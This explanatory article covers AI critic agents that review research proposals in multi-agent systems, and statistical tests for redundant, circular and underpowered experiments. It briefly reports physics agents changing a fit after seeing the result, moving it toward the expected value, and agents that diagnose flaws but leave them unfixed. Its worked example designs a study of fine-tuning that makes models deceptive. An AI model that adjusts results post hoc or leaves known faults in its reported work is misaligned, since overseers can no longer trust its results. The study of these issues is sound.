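# AI critics in multi-agent review of research proposals: detecting redundancy, circularity and untestable nulls

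## How a critique loop reviews a research proposal

In a multi-agent research system, several AI agents share the work of a scientific study. Each agent is a language model with its own role and instructions, and often with tools such as web search or code execution. In some of these systems, a proposer agent writes a research proposal and a critic agent looks for faults in it before anyone runs an experiment. The proposer then revises or drops the proposal. This procedure is called a critique loop. Its usefulness depends on which faults the critic finds. Three kinds can ruin a study even if researchers carry it out well: an experiment may add nothing to the rest of the plan or to published work, its design may already determine its result, or a null result (one that shows no detectable effect) may have no clear interpretation.

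In one example proposal, the research question is whether a daily text message helps patients who forget to take their tablets. The main hypothesis, which the central experiment tests, is that patients who get the message take a larger share of their doses. The experiment randomly assigns patients to receive messages or none. The measure is the share of doses taken, which an electronic pill bottle records. A decision rule sets in advance what the researchers will conclude from each possible result. For instance, they might conclude that the messages work only if the difference is at least five percentage points and larger than chance would readily produce.

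Fixing this plan takes a few sentences, but a finished study with the same flaw has to be run again. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) report that their agents took about ten hours for each particle-physics analysis, from a short written request to a full report. Laboratory work takes longer. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested drug combinations that Google's Co-Scientist system had proposed for leukaemia. The cells needed 72 to 96 hours of exposure before the team could measure the effect, and the team ran every experiment three times.

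Corrections made early are also easier to trust. In one analysis, the physics agents measured Higgs bosons decaying into tau particles. Their first fit to the real data gave a signal 0.34 times as strong as theory predicts, with an uncertainty of 1.20. They had given the dominant background process an arbitrary margin of 35 per cent, although they had also measured that background directly. When they put the measurement into the fit, the signal moved to 1.20, with an uncertainty of 1.13. The change was sensible, but they made it after the result was visible, and it moved the result towards the expected value. If a reviewer had required the change in the plan, readers would know that the result had not prompted it.

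### One pass through the loop

The proposer drafts the plan, and the critic writes objections to it. Suppose the reminder study has twenty patients in each group. A competent critic would object that the study has low power, meaning it has little chance of detecting a five-point difference if one exists. The proposer concedes the point or argues against it, perhaps with a published estimate of how much patients vary. It then revises the plan, by adding patients or aiming to detect a larger effect, and the critic reads the new version because the changes can introduce new faults.

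A critique loop needs a stopping rule. Some loops run until no serious objection remains, while others stop after a set number of rounds, when the budget runs out, or when a human decides. A loop that stops after a set number of rounds can end with a known fault still in the plan.

Before these research systems existed, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to find faults in summaries of stories and articles, so that human evaluators would miss fewer of them. They separated four tasks that a critique loop still contains: judging whether a text has any flaw, writing a criticism that points to the flaw, judging whether that criticism is valid, and rewriting the text in response. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. The models' ability to state a flaw lagged behind their ability to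 detect one, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. This matters to a proposer, which can't tell what to fix from a verdict of "weak" alone. Only the large models improved their summaries after criticism.

In their main experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Evaluators who saw the model's criticisms found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent without help. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71 per cent with help, 73 per cent without), so the gain did not come from evaluators accepting more invalid criticisms. A reader can check a summary against the original text, but a research proposal has no original to check against.

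### Critics inside research systems

Saunders and colleagues kept a human between the critic and the final judgement. Later systems, such as the Virtual Lab, let the critic address the proposer directly. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues built the Virtual Lab and used it to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. Their preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, describes a "principal investigator" agent that leads a team of specialist agents and a critic. According to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), every project has a critic. In each round of a meeting, the specialists respond, then the critic comments, and then the principal investigator draws the discussion together and asks further questions. The principal investigator gives the answer after the last round, so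 the critic has no veto.

Zou told Pete Farley, writing for the research institute Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, that the critic was "quite essential" and reduced hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. This is a designer's testimony, not a measurement. Two of the system's 92 nanobodies bound to the spike protein of recent variants, but that result doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

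Google's Co-Scientist assigns criticism to two agents. One of them, the Reflection agent, acts as a peer reviewer, and Gottweis and colleagues describe its reviews as increasingly intensive. A quick first review, without any tools, discards ideas that are plainly flawed or already known. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search. A "deep verification" review then breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, checks each one separately, and judges whether any wrong assumption is fundamental or repairable. The agent can also simulate a proposed experiment step by step to find ways it might fail. This simulation comes closest to a check of experimental design, and it relies on the model's ability to predict how the experiment would go.

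The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and scores them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each contest. Gottweis and colleagues want the ranking to direct scientists' time and computing power to the most promising candidates. Elo ratings are relative, so if every proposal in the tournament has the same fault, one of them still finishes first. Only the Reflection agent's reviews could have removed that proposal. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology system in which a language model also compares all eligible hypotheses in pairs, on the ground that untested ideas have no direct empirical score. The system adds a step in which an agent proposes new experiments when the existing evidence cannot separate rival explanations.

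### Two contrasting designs

*MECA* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that writes mathematical conjectures. Its critics follow unusually explicit rules to examine a research direction before the system pursues it, although there are no experiments to review.

The proposer fills in a record with the research direction, the closest known result, the premises it may use, the main obstacle and at least two ways the idea could fail. An automatic check confirms that the record is complete. A mathematical critic then picks the weakest claim, attempts the first real step of a derivation and works through a small concrete case. If the critic passes the idea without showing such a calculation, another automatic check changes the pass to "audit incomplete". A separate research critic finds the closest earlier result in a fixed set of sources, sets aside whatever follows from it by routine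 steps, and checks whether anything worth proving is left.

The two critics together rate each idea on four dimensions, and an idea goes forward only if it survives on all of them. Long and colleagues keep the ratings separate "so that one passing dimension cannot conceal a blocker in another". If the ratings were averaged, high marks for novelty could offset a false premise.

When a fault is local, the proposer receives all the blocking findings at once and must return a complete new version. The repair may narrow the assumptions but may not inflate the claimed advance. A false, duplicate or trivial idea must be replaced with a different one. In one of the paper's experiments, each line of work was limited to four repairs and three replacements. MECA abandons a line that uses these up, and never lowers the standard for approval because attempts have run out.

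The physics system of Moreno and colleagues reviews each stage of an analysis, and its reviewers mostly read completed work. The closest it comes to proposal review is its review of the opening strategy document, which sets out the signal and backgrounds, the event selection, the sources of uncertainty and the region of data that must stay hidden until the method is final.

The panel's reviewers differ in what they may see. The physics reviewer gets only the original request and the document under review. Moreno and colleagues withhold the methodology specification, the field's conventions, the review checklists and all earlier feedback because they want the judgement of an outside referee. The critical reviewer gets the specification and the conventions. It goes through the conventions row by row and also looks for anything a competing group would have that this analysis lacks. Having both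 reviewers is useful because the critical reviewer can find departures from the specification but is badly placed to notice that the specification itself is wrong. The physics reviewer can notice such an error, but may miss a requirement that every specialist takes for granted.

Each objection is graded A if it blocks approval, B if it weakens the analysis, or C if it concerns style or clarity. An arbiter agent reads all the reviews and either passes the work, sends it back, or refers it to a human or an earlier stage. Work that goes back cannot advance until the agents have dealt with every A. When only one reviewer has raised an objection, the arbiter itself decides whether the objection is valid. It can reject a mistaken criticism this way, but it can also dismiss the one reviewer who was right. MECA's separate ratings prevent that dismissal but leave an idea more exposed to a single mistaken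 critic. Moreno and colleagues chose the make-up of their panel by rule of thumb and leave a systematic comparison to future work.

### Choices that affect what a critic can find

Moreno and colleagues ran the executor, reviewers and arbiter on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Gottweis and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 for every agent in Co-Scientist. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, warns that such teams can become echo chambers because agents with different role prompts still share the underlying model's biases. If the proposer misses a fault because it was never trained to check for it, a critic built on the same model will probably miss it too. But Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both writing and critique so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its own mistakes.

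A critic that has followed the whole discussion may have absorbed the proposer's reasons for thinking the plan sound. The physics system starts every agent as a fresh process with no memory. MECA adds a late reviewer, the Final Challenger, which sees the conjecture and its sources but neither the supporting arguments nor the earlier critics' decisions, so that it does not accept an incoherent conjecture because a proof looks plausible. Co-Scientist instead passes lessons from one round of reviews to the next. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against a neurological disease, where 90 per cent of reviews include the criticism that a candidate may not cross from the blood into the brain. The system adds a summary of past reviews to the agents' prompts so that every later review will check this, but the summary could also pass on a mistaken criticism.

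A critic without access to the literature cannot reliably tell an old idea from a new one. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas that other researchers had already published. The agent scored the ideas' novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The test covered only overlap with earlier work, not other aspects of study design.

Additional critics can catch a wider range of faults, but *Towards Scientific Intelligence* notes that they also require more model calls and that their contradictory advice must be reconciled. Whether several critics outperform one has to be tested in controlled experiments. A correct objection can be ignored if critics only advise, as in the Virtual Lab, but if they can block proposals, a wrong objection can stop a good one or force a pointless revision.

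### Four measures of a critic's work

To score a critic, researchers need a reference label, which is a verdict from another source (usually experts) that they treat as correct. A *false approval* is when the critic passes a proposal labeled flawed, and a *false rejection* is when it rejects one labeled sound. A *false alarm* is a specific criticism that is wrong or does not matter. *Uptake* is whether the proposer acts on a valid criticism.

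Two critics can be equally accurate even if one is useless. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are flawed. A critic that approves everything makes 10 false approvals and is right 90 per cent of the time. A critic that rejects all 10 flawed proposals and 10 of the 90 sound ones is also right 90 per cent of the time. Their scores match only because 10 per cent of the proposals are flawed. If half were flawed, and each critic rejected the same share of flawed and sound proposals as before, the first would be right 50 per cent of the time and the second about 94 per cent.

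Data from most running systems reveal only some of their critics' errors. Long and colleagues gave an automated prover 100 conjectures that had passed MECA's critics. It proved 35 and refuted 11, and both outcomes count as successes because the statements were meant to be open to either. Of the remaining 54, Long and colleagues traced 10 to defects in the statement: six lacked an assumption, two were ambiguous and two offered too little to work with. Those 10 are, in effect, false approvals. Counting false rejections would require an independent verdict on each idea the critics rejected.

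Verdicts also don't show whether the critic's reasons are right. Suppose the critic rejects the reminder study for lacking a control group, when the study has one and its real fault is that twenty patients per group are too few. The rejection counts as correct because it matches the reference label, but the criticism is a false alarm, and a proposer who follows it won't fix the sample size.

A correct criticism improves a proposal only if the proposer acts on it, and Moreno and colleagues often saw agents fail to do so. The agents wrote thorough first drafts and identified the problems in them, but did not always fix those problems, in some cases because the fix would have needed another analysis of similar size. Moreno and colleagues call this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" and describe it as the most characteristic feature of how the agents worked.

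## The logic of redundant, circular and untestable experiments

A short probability calculation is usually enough to check a critic's claim that a plan is redundant, circular or has an untestable null, and sometimes it shows that the claim is wrong.

An invented proposal concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a small set of examples. The proposer suspects that fine-tuning a model on exaggerated sales scripts makes it give more deceptive answers, even to questions that have nothing to do with selling. An answer counts as deceptive if it is false and the model gives the true answer when asked plainly. Experiment 1 tests this main hypothesis by comparing models trained on the scripts with models trained on an equal number of honest product descriptions. Experiment 2 varies the number of scripts from 500 to 4,000 to test for dose dependence, which means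 that the rise in deceptive answers grows with the amount of training data.

Experiment 2 tests whether the rise grows, which it cannot do if there is no rise. Experiment 2 is therefore a dependent test, and it must come out null whenever the main hypothesis is false, apart from the occasional false positive. A critic might object that the proposer shouldn't pay for experiment 2 until experiment 1 has succeeded. The strength of that objection depends on how much experiment 2 could still add once the first result is in.

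### What the second experiment adds

Suppose the proposer assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the main hypothesis, and a probability of 0.5 to dose dependence if the effect exists. There are then three possibilities: no effect (0.5), an effect without dose dependence (0.25) and an effect with it (0.25). Both experiments have a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and their results are independent given which possibility is true.

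Experiment 1 then comes out positive with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. Real effects account for 0.4 of that 0.425, so a positive result raises the probability of an effect to 0.4 ÷ 0.425, or 0.94. The probability of dose dependence is half the probability of an effect, or 0.47. Experiment 2 will then come out positive with probability 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.05, about 0.40. Nobody can predict that result with confidence, so the experiment is worth running.

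After a null in experiment 1, the probability of an effect falls to 0.17 and that of dose dependence to 0.09. Experiment 2 then has only about a 0.12 probability of a positive result, so the proposer could predict a null without running it and be right about 88 per cent of the time. About two in five positive results would be false.

| Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Probability of this pair | Probability of an effect | Probability of dose dependence |
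|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Positive | Null | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Null | Positive | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Null | Null | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A proposer who runs both experiments regardless of the first result ends up in the bottom row about half the time, where the second null lowers the probability of an effect only from 0.17 to 0.11. The redundancy is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much information experiment 2 adds. This is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. On average, experiment 2 adds 0.48 bits about dose dependence after a positive experiment 1 and 0.19 bits after a null.

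Running experiment 2 alone creates a different problem, because a null result cannot distinguish scripts that have no effect from scripts that do the same harm at every dose. A null has a probability of 0.95 in both cases, so the first explanation remains twice as likely as the second (0.5 against 0.25 before the experiment, 0.62 against 0.31 afterwards). The null is still evidence against dose dependence, whose probability drops from 0.25 to 0.07.

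Published work can make an experiment redundant in the same way. If an earlier paper has already reported a positive experiment 1, with the same error rates, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.94. Another positive result would raise that to 0.996, but a failed repeat would lower it to 0.77. Overlap with prior work is therefore a weak objection to a replication if its failure would change people's minds.

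### Running the experiments in order

The usual remedy is to run experiment 2 only if experiment 1 succeeds. With these numbers, the proposer then runs it 42.5 per cent of the time.

The order also limits false claims. If the scripts have no effect and the proposer runs both experiments, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², nearly 10 per cent. Drug trials that measure several outcomes have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives an example in which each independent outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the drug. With ten outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is about 22 per cent.

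One solution in the guidance is fixed-sequence testing. Researchers choose the order of the tests in advance, run each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure. They need no further correction because the chance of making any false claim stays at or below 5 per cent. In the fine-tuning proposal, if there is no effect, any false claim has to begin with a false positive in experiment 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If there is an effect without dose dependence, a positive result in experiment 1 is correct and only experiment 2 can produce a false claim, again no more than 5 per cent of the time.

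The drawback is that once one test fails, no later outcome can count as significant. In the FDA example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) Under the fixed sequence, the second outcome does not count as significant because the first one failed. It would have counted under the Bonferroni method, which splits the 0.05 equally between the two tests. Researchers often can't tell in advance which order is best.

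The order is obvious for the fine-tuning proposal, because an effect has to exist before it can have a shape. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) describes a similar order in physics. She writes that statistical reasoning about the eclipse tests of Einstein's theory let physicists ask first whether starlight really bends, and by how much, and then whether the sun's gravity is the cause.

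The gate lowers the chance of finding a real dose dependence from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because both experiments must succeed. If experiment 1 had a power of 0.15, the chance would be 0.12. A critic who recommends the gate should therefore first check the power of experiment 1.

When fine-tuning runs take little compute and delay is a serious problem, a single experiment can test both the effect and its dose dependence. For each number of scripts, the proposer trains some models on that many scripts and others on the same number of honest descriptions. The overall difference between scripts and descriptions tests the effect, and the trend across sizes tests dose dependence. The fixed sequence then determines only what the proposer may claim, since all the models are trained anyway.

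### When the critic's objection fails

Experiment 2 can still be informative after a null, which is a problem for a critic who calls it worthless. In the third row of the table, a positive result raises the probability of an effect from 0.17 to 0.64. When experiment 2 is run alone, a positive result raises it from 0.5 to 0.89. If there is no effect, a positive dose trend can only be a false positive, so the dependence behind the critic's objection also makes a positive trend good evidence for the main hypothesis.

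*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system built on this principle. The system is called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One agent takes a broad hypothesis and designs a series of narrower tests, and another runs them on existing data. Huang and colleagues require that the null hypothesis of every sub-test be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Experiment 2 meets this condition.

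The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies the e-values together. With a tolerated error rate of 0.1, it accepts the main hypothesis once the product reaches 10. In one run, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and gave a p-value of 1.0, which brought the product to 0.5. The second, on correlated gene activity, gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third returned no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78. The first test's null result lowered the product but didn't refute the hypothesis, because a gene can affect a protein without physically touching that protein's partners.

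The condition matters because a sub-test that violates it can come out positive when the main hypothesis is false. In the fine-tuning proposal, a test of whether the scripts make answers longer would violate it, because they may well do so without making the model any less honest. POPPER has a relevance checker, a language model that rates how strongly the main null implies each sub-test's null and discards weak candidates. To test the checker's value, Huang and colleagues shuffled their data so that no real effects remained. On two collections of gene hypotheses, the full system wrongly accepted 8 and 9 per cent, compared with 34 and 30 per cent without the checker.

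The checker was somewhat lenient. It rated 85 per cent of a sample of 90 tests as strongly implied, while three of the researchers, using the same scale, passed 77 per cent. The team attributed 17.2 per cent of the system's failures to tests that broke the implication. The choice of model mattered more. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system wrongly accepted 78 per cent of the shuffled hypotheses in one of the gene collections.

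These models are now old, and POPPER tests hypotheses on existing data instead of reviewing written proposals. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that an AI check can pick out sub-tests that bear on a main hypothesis. POPPER's design agent also revises its tests to avoid redundant ones, but the main comparison doesn't include a version without that step, so the step's contribution is unknown.

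A critic can also wrongly reject a test of mechanism because the effect it would explain hasn't been shown yet. Suppose the proposer adds an experiment on whether the scripts increase deception by making the model more eager to please. The critic might object that the proposer should first show that the scripts increase deception. Many social scientists have followed this rule since Reuben Baron and David Kenny set it out in 1986. Baron and Kenny called the intermediate step (here, eagerness to please) a mediator, and required a significant total effect before any claim of mediation.

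Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called “Full” or “Complete” Mediation*, write the total effect as *c* = *a* × *b* + *d*, where *a* is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, *b* is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and *d* is the effect of the treatment through other routes. Suppose the scripts raise eagerness by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of eagerness raises deception by 0.6. The indirect effect is 0.3. But the scripts also contain legal disclaimers, which teach the model to qualify its claims and lower deception by 0.3. The total effect is zero, so Experiment 1 correctly gives a null result even though the mechanism is real. A developer who removed the disclaimers would get a more deceptive model. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* also describes large opposing effects that nearly cancel.

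Han and colleagues prove that the total-effect test can wrongly reject mediation even when the whole effect runs through the mediator, so nothing cancels it. Suppose both links have a strength of 0.4, there is no other route, and the treatment and the noise in each variable have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 observations, a test of either link detects it about 98 per cent of the time. The total effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a test detects it about 32 per cent of the time.

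The old rule has some merit. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* explains that researchers adopted it because common causes are less likely to bias tests of the total effect. The proposer can randomly assign scripts to models, but not eagerness. If fine-tuning damages some models more than others, the damage might make those models both more eager and more deceptive, and eagerness would wrongly appear to cause the deception. Even so, recent opinion has moved towards dropping the rule. A critic of the mechanism experiment can reasonably ask how the proposer will rule out common causes, but it raises a false alarm if it insists that experiment 1 must succeed first.

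The wording of the main hypothesis can also mislead a critic. If experiment 1 uses only 500 scripts and deception starts to rise at 2,000, a null result in experiment 1 and a positive result in experiment 2 can both be correct. Experiment 2 depends on scripts raising deception at some dose in the tested range, which need not be 500.

### How a design can contain its own answer

The result of a redundant experiment still depends on the facts. In a circular experiment, the result follows from definitions, from how the researchers made the data, or from using the same information to develop a claim and to check it, so it tends to be positive whether or not the hypothesis is true.

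The simplest way to make an experiment circular is through its definitions. Suppose the proposer counts an answer as deceptive if it contains phrases from a list of sales language, and drew up that list from the training scripts. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the language of its examples, so the "deception" rate will rise even if every answer is true. The measurement is still a useful check that the training worked, but presenting it as a finding about deception is circular.

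Shared labels are harder to spot because the definition looks sound. Suppose the proposer uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to select the most deceptive scripts from a large archive and then to score the fine-tuned models' answers. The classifier wrongly marks 30 per cent of boastful but true statements as deceptive. The selection therefore favours boastful scripts, and the trained models become boastful. If 5 per cent of answers are lies both before and after training, but the boastful share of the true answers rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the measured deception rate rises from about 8 to 22 per cent even though only the tone has changed. A second classifier would help only if its errors were different, which could be checked against human labels on a sample of answers.

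The third route is to select and test on the same data. Suppose the scripts have no effect, and the proposer scores 1,000 questions by how much more deceptively the script-trained models answered them, so the scores are pure noise. The proposer keeps the top ten as "the questions that reveal deception" and reports the average rise on those. If the scores are normally distributed, that average will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, which would look like an enormous effect. The expected rise on fresh answers to the same ten questions is zero.

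Neuroscientists call this double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether an object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the scans to select the points in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions. They then divided the scans into a training half and a test half, and tried to predict from the activity patterns which judgement a person was making and what kind of object the person saw. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both, where guessing would give 50. When the team replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equivalent results.

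A critic that only checks for a held-out test set would have approved this analysis, even though the test half had influenced the selection and so was not independent. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so double use of the data had created that finding. It had also exaggerated the accuracy for the kind of object, which fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant.

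The distortion can also be too small to notice. In a second demonstration, the team simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B. They selected points by comparing A with a different condition, D, and then tested for a difference between A and B. Although no difference existed, 20 of 100 simulations gave a significant result at the 0.05 level, about four times the intended rate. This happened because the selection favoured points where noise had raised the response to A.

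The practice was common among experts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42 per cent) of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They do not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may rest on other evidence. But they call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and it makes the results more attractive to reviewers too.

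Circularity can also arise when researchers divide cases into groups after seeing the data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall response to a treatment. The researchers divide them by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. The same would happen with models grouped by their deception scores before training. Unusually low scores are partly due to chance, so those models will tend to score higher next time even if the training has no effect.

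A circular study can also be redundant. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes studies that use circular reasoning to present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade. Rubinov proposes building that knowledge into a benchmark model and testing each supposed discovery against it.

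The proposer can select questions without making the test circular. One way is to choose them using one set of models and test the hypothesis on another. Another is to choose them by a quantity unrelated to the comparison, such as the average deception rate across both groups. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that the second method sometimes leaves a hidden dependence, so testing on fresh data is safer.

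### Null results with no clear meaning

Suppose the budget for experiment 1 covers 20 models in each group, and the proposer expects the scripts to raise deception by 0.3 standard deviations. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/20), or 0.32 standard deviations. The expected effect is slightly less than one standard error, while a significant result needs a difference of about two, so the power is only about 0.15.

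With a power of 0.15 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a null result has a probability of 0.85 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it is not. Starting from even odds, a null lowers the probability of the effect from 0.50 to only 0.47. With a power of 0.8, it would have lowered it to 0.17. A positive result is also weaker evidence at the lower power, raising the probability to 0.75 instead of 0.94.

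Power always refers to an effect of a particular size. The same 40 models would give a power of about 0.8 to detect an effect of 0.9 standard deviations. A critic who objects to twenty per group has to name the effect the proposer needs to detect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives 176 per group for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a power of 0.8.

Researchers often treat an inconclusive null result as proof that there is no effect. By August 2016, 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", and Lakens found that almost all of them relied only on a non-significant result. The scientific literature used to train language models presumably contains many such claims.

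Researchers can use an equivalence test to argue that a meaningful effect is absent. They first state the smallest effect that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* takes an example from back pain, which patients rate on a scale of 100 millimetres. Patients say they feel slightly better when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so a treatment that shifts ratings by less has no meaningful effect. The researchers then run two tests, one against an effect at least this large in the positive direction and one against the same in the negative direction. If they can reject both, they conclude that the true effect lies in between and is too small to matter.

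An equivalence test combined with an ordinary significance test allows four outcomes. The tests may show that the effect differs from zero, that it is negligibly small, or both, since a very large study can detect a trivial effect. If they show neither, the result is undetermined, which is the case called an untestable null.

A critic can often tell before an experiment runs that it won't be able to support a null result. Suppose the fine-tuning proposer plans to declare the scripts harmless if the data exclude effects beyond 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. This requires a 90 per cent confidence interval that fits between −0.3 and 0.3. With 20 models per group, the interval extends about 0.53 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so it can't fit whatever the data. For an 80 per cent chance of success when the true effect is zero, the proposer would need 191 models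 per group, slightly more than the 176 needed for an ordinary test.

If 191 is not feasible, the proposer can test for a larger effect. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical reason for a particular bound should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 models per group, that would be about 0.41 standard deviations. A null result would then rule out large rises in deception but not smaller ones.

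A larger sample doesn't help if the measure cannot detect deception. The questions may be so simple that no model lies about them, or the scoring may miss subtle lies. Researchers guard against this with a positive control, a condition in which they already know the effect is present. The proposer could include some models trained directly to lie. If these score no higher than the others, a null result for the sales scripts is not evidence that the scripts have no effect.

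*Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* mentions a study of music and verbal learning that included something close to a positive control. Its participants learned the words (p < 0.001), which showed only that the task could measure learning. The study also tested for linear and curved trends in the learning, and both were significant. None of these results answered the main question, which was about music. A critic could fairly call them redundant as discoveries, but without the learning check, a null result for music would have been harder to interpret.

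A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect in question. Models that lie in every answer are easy to catch, so the proposer would learn more by mixing known lies into honest answers at roughly the rate the hypothesis predicts.

### Popper and Mayo on what makes a real test

Circular designs and untestable nulls share a flaw that Karl Popper (1962) illustrated with the work of the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper recalls that Adler took each new case as confirmation of his theory. He then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men equally well. Since it could explain any behaviour, fitting one more case to it confirmed very little.

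Einstein's theory was different because it made a risky prediction, that light bends towards heavy bodies, and observers could have found otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The fine-tuning proposal could easily break this rule. The proposer might read a rise in deceptive answers as support for the hypothesis, and a fall as a sign that the models have learned to hide their deception. Every result would then support the hypothesis, and a larger sample would not fix the problem.

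Popper accepted that measurement error or bias can produce an observation that only seems to contradict a theory, so one conflicting result is never enough to refute it. Adequate statistical power and positive controls give researchers grounds for attributing a null result to a false hypothesis rather than a flawed experiment.

In Mayo's version of the idea, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Mayo calls a test severe if it meets the second condition. In a circular design, the data agree with the hypothesis, but they would have agreed even if it were false, so the second condition fails. An underpowered null result also fails the second condition when someone uses it to claim that there is no effect. With 20 models per group, the data would have appeared to agree with that claim 85 per cent of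 the time even if the scripts raised deception by 0.3 standard deviations.

Once the data are in, severity also shows which effects a particular null result rules out. Suppose the 20 script-trained models score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the others. If the true effect were 0.8, a study of this size would have found a larger difference 99 per cent of the time, so an effect that big is very unlikely. If the true effect were 0.3, it would have done so about 74 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence against 0.3. With 176 models per group, the 74 per cent would rise to 97 per cent.

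The strength of a test also depends on which alternatives are compared. Mayo discusses an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers in which someone sees one white swan. The sighting is far more probable if 90 per cent of swans are white than if all swans are black. But it hardly tests the 90 per cent figure, because that figure hasn't been compared with 30 or 60 per cent. The fine-tuning proposer would make the same mistake by comparing script-trained models only with models that had no fine-tuning. A rise would be strong evidence against there being no effect, but would leave open the possibility that any fine-tuning makes models less truthful. The design includes honest product descriptions to test that possibility.

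These three critics of Mayo are Bayesians, who reason from the probabilities of hypotheses, as the worked example above does. They hold that once the data are in, the strength of the evidence does not depend on how severe the test was. Mayo disagrees, partly because researchers can choose a hypothesis to fit the data after seeing them. The dispute matters less for a critic of proposals, because before any data exist, both approaches require the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. A plan that cannot supply those probabilities has a problem under either approach.

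### What to ask about each fault

To detect redundancy, the critic should ask whether an experiment could still change a conclusion given each possible result of the others. In the fine-tuning proposal, experiment 2 could do so after a positive result in experiment 1 but only rarely after a null, which is a reason to run experiment 1 first rather than delete experiment 2. The critic also has to check that the dependence is real, because a test of mechanism may look dependent on the total effect and still succeed when that effect is zero.

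To detect circularity, a critic asks what in the design would make the result come out differently if the hypothesis were false. The critic can answer by tracing where each label, threshold and selected question came from. If the proposer has code, a more direct check is to run the whole analysis, including the selection, on random data, since any finding that still appears was built into the design.

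To identify an untestable null, the critic has to calculate which effect sizes a null result would rule out. With 20 models per group, it can work out before any training that a null result would not rule out a rise of 0.3 standard deviations. The proposer can then add more models, settle for ruling out only larger effects, or drop the experiment.

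## Experiments with flaws planted in proposals and papers

To measure whether a critic detects a flaw, a researcher needs a proposal known to contain one. The most direct way to get one is to add a flaw to a sound proposal. The researcher then knows exactly where the flaw is and doesn't have to rely on experts, who may disagree or overlook it. Experimenters have tested human referees in the same way. However, a critic's score depends heavily on which flaws the experimenters chose to plant, and these may differ from the mistakes proposers really make.

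Most of these experiments use finished papers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposal review. Each of its 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiments contains a design from a published paper, rewritten as a proposal, and a copy with one planted flaw. A language model reads both and picks the sounder design.

### Building the pairs

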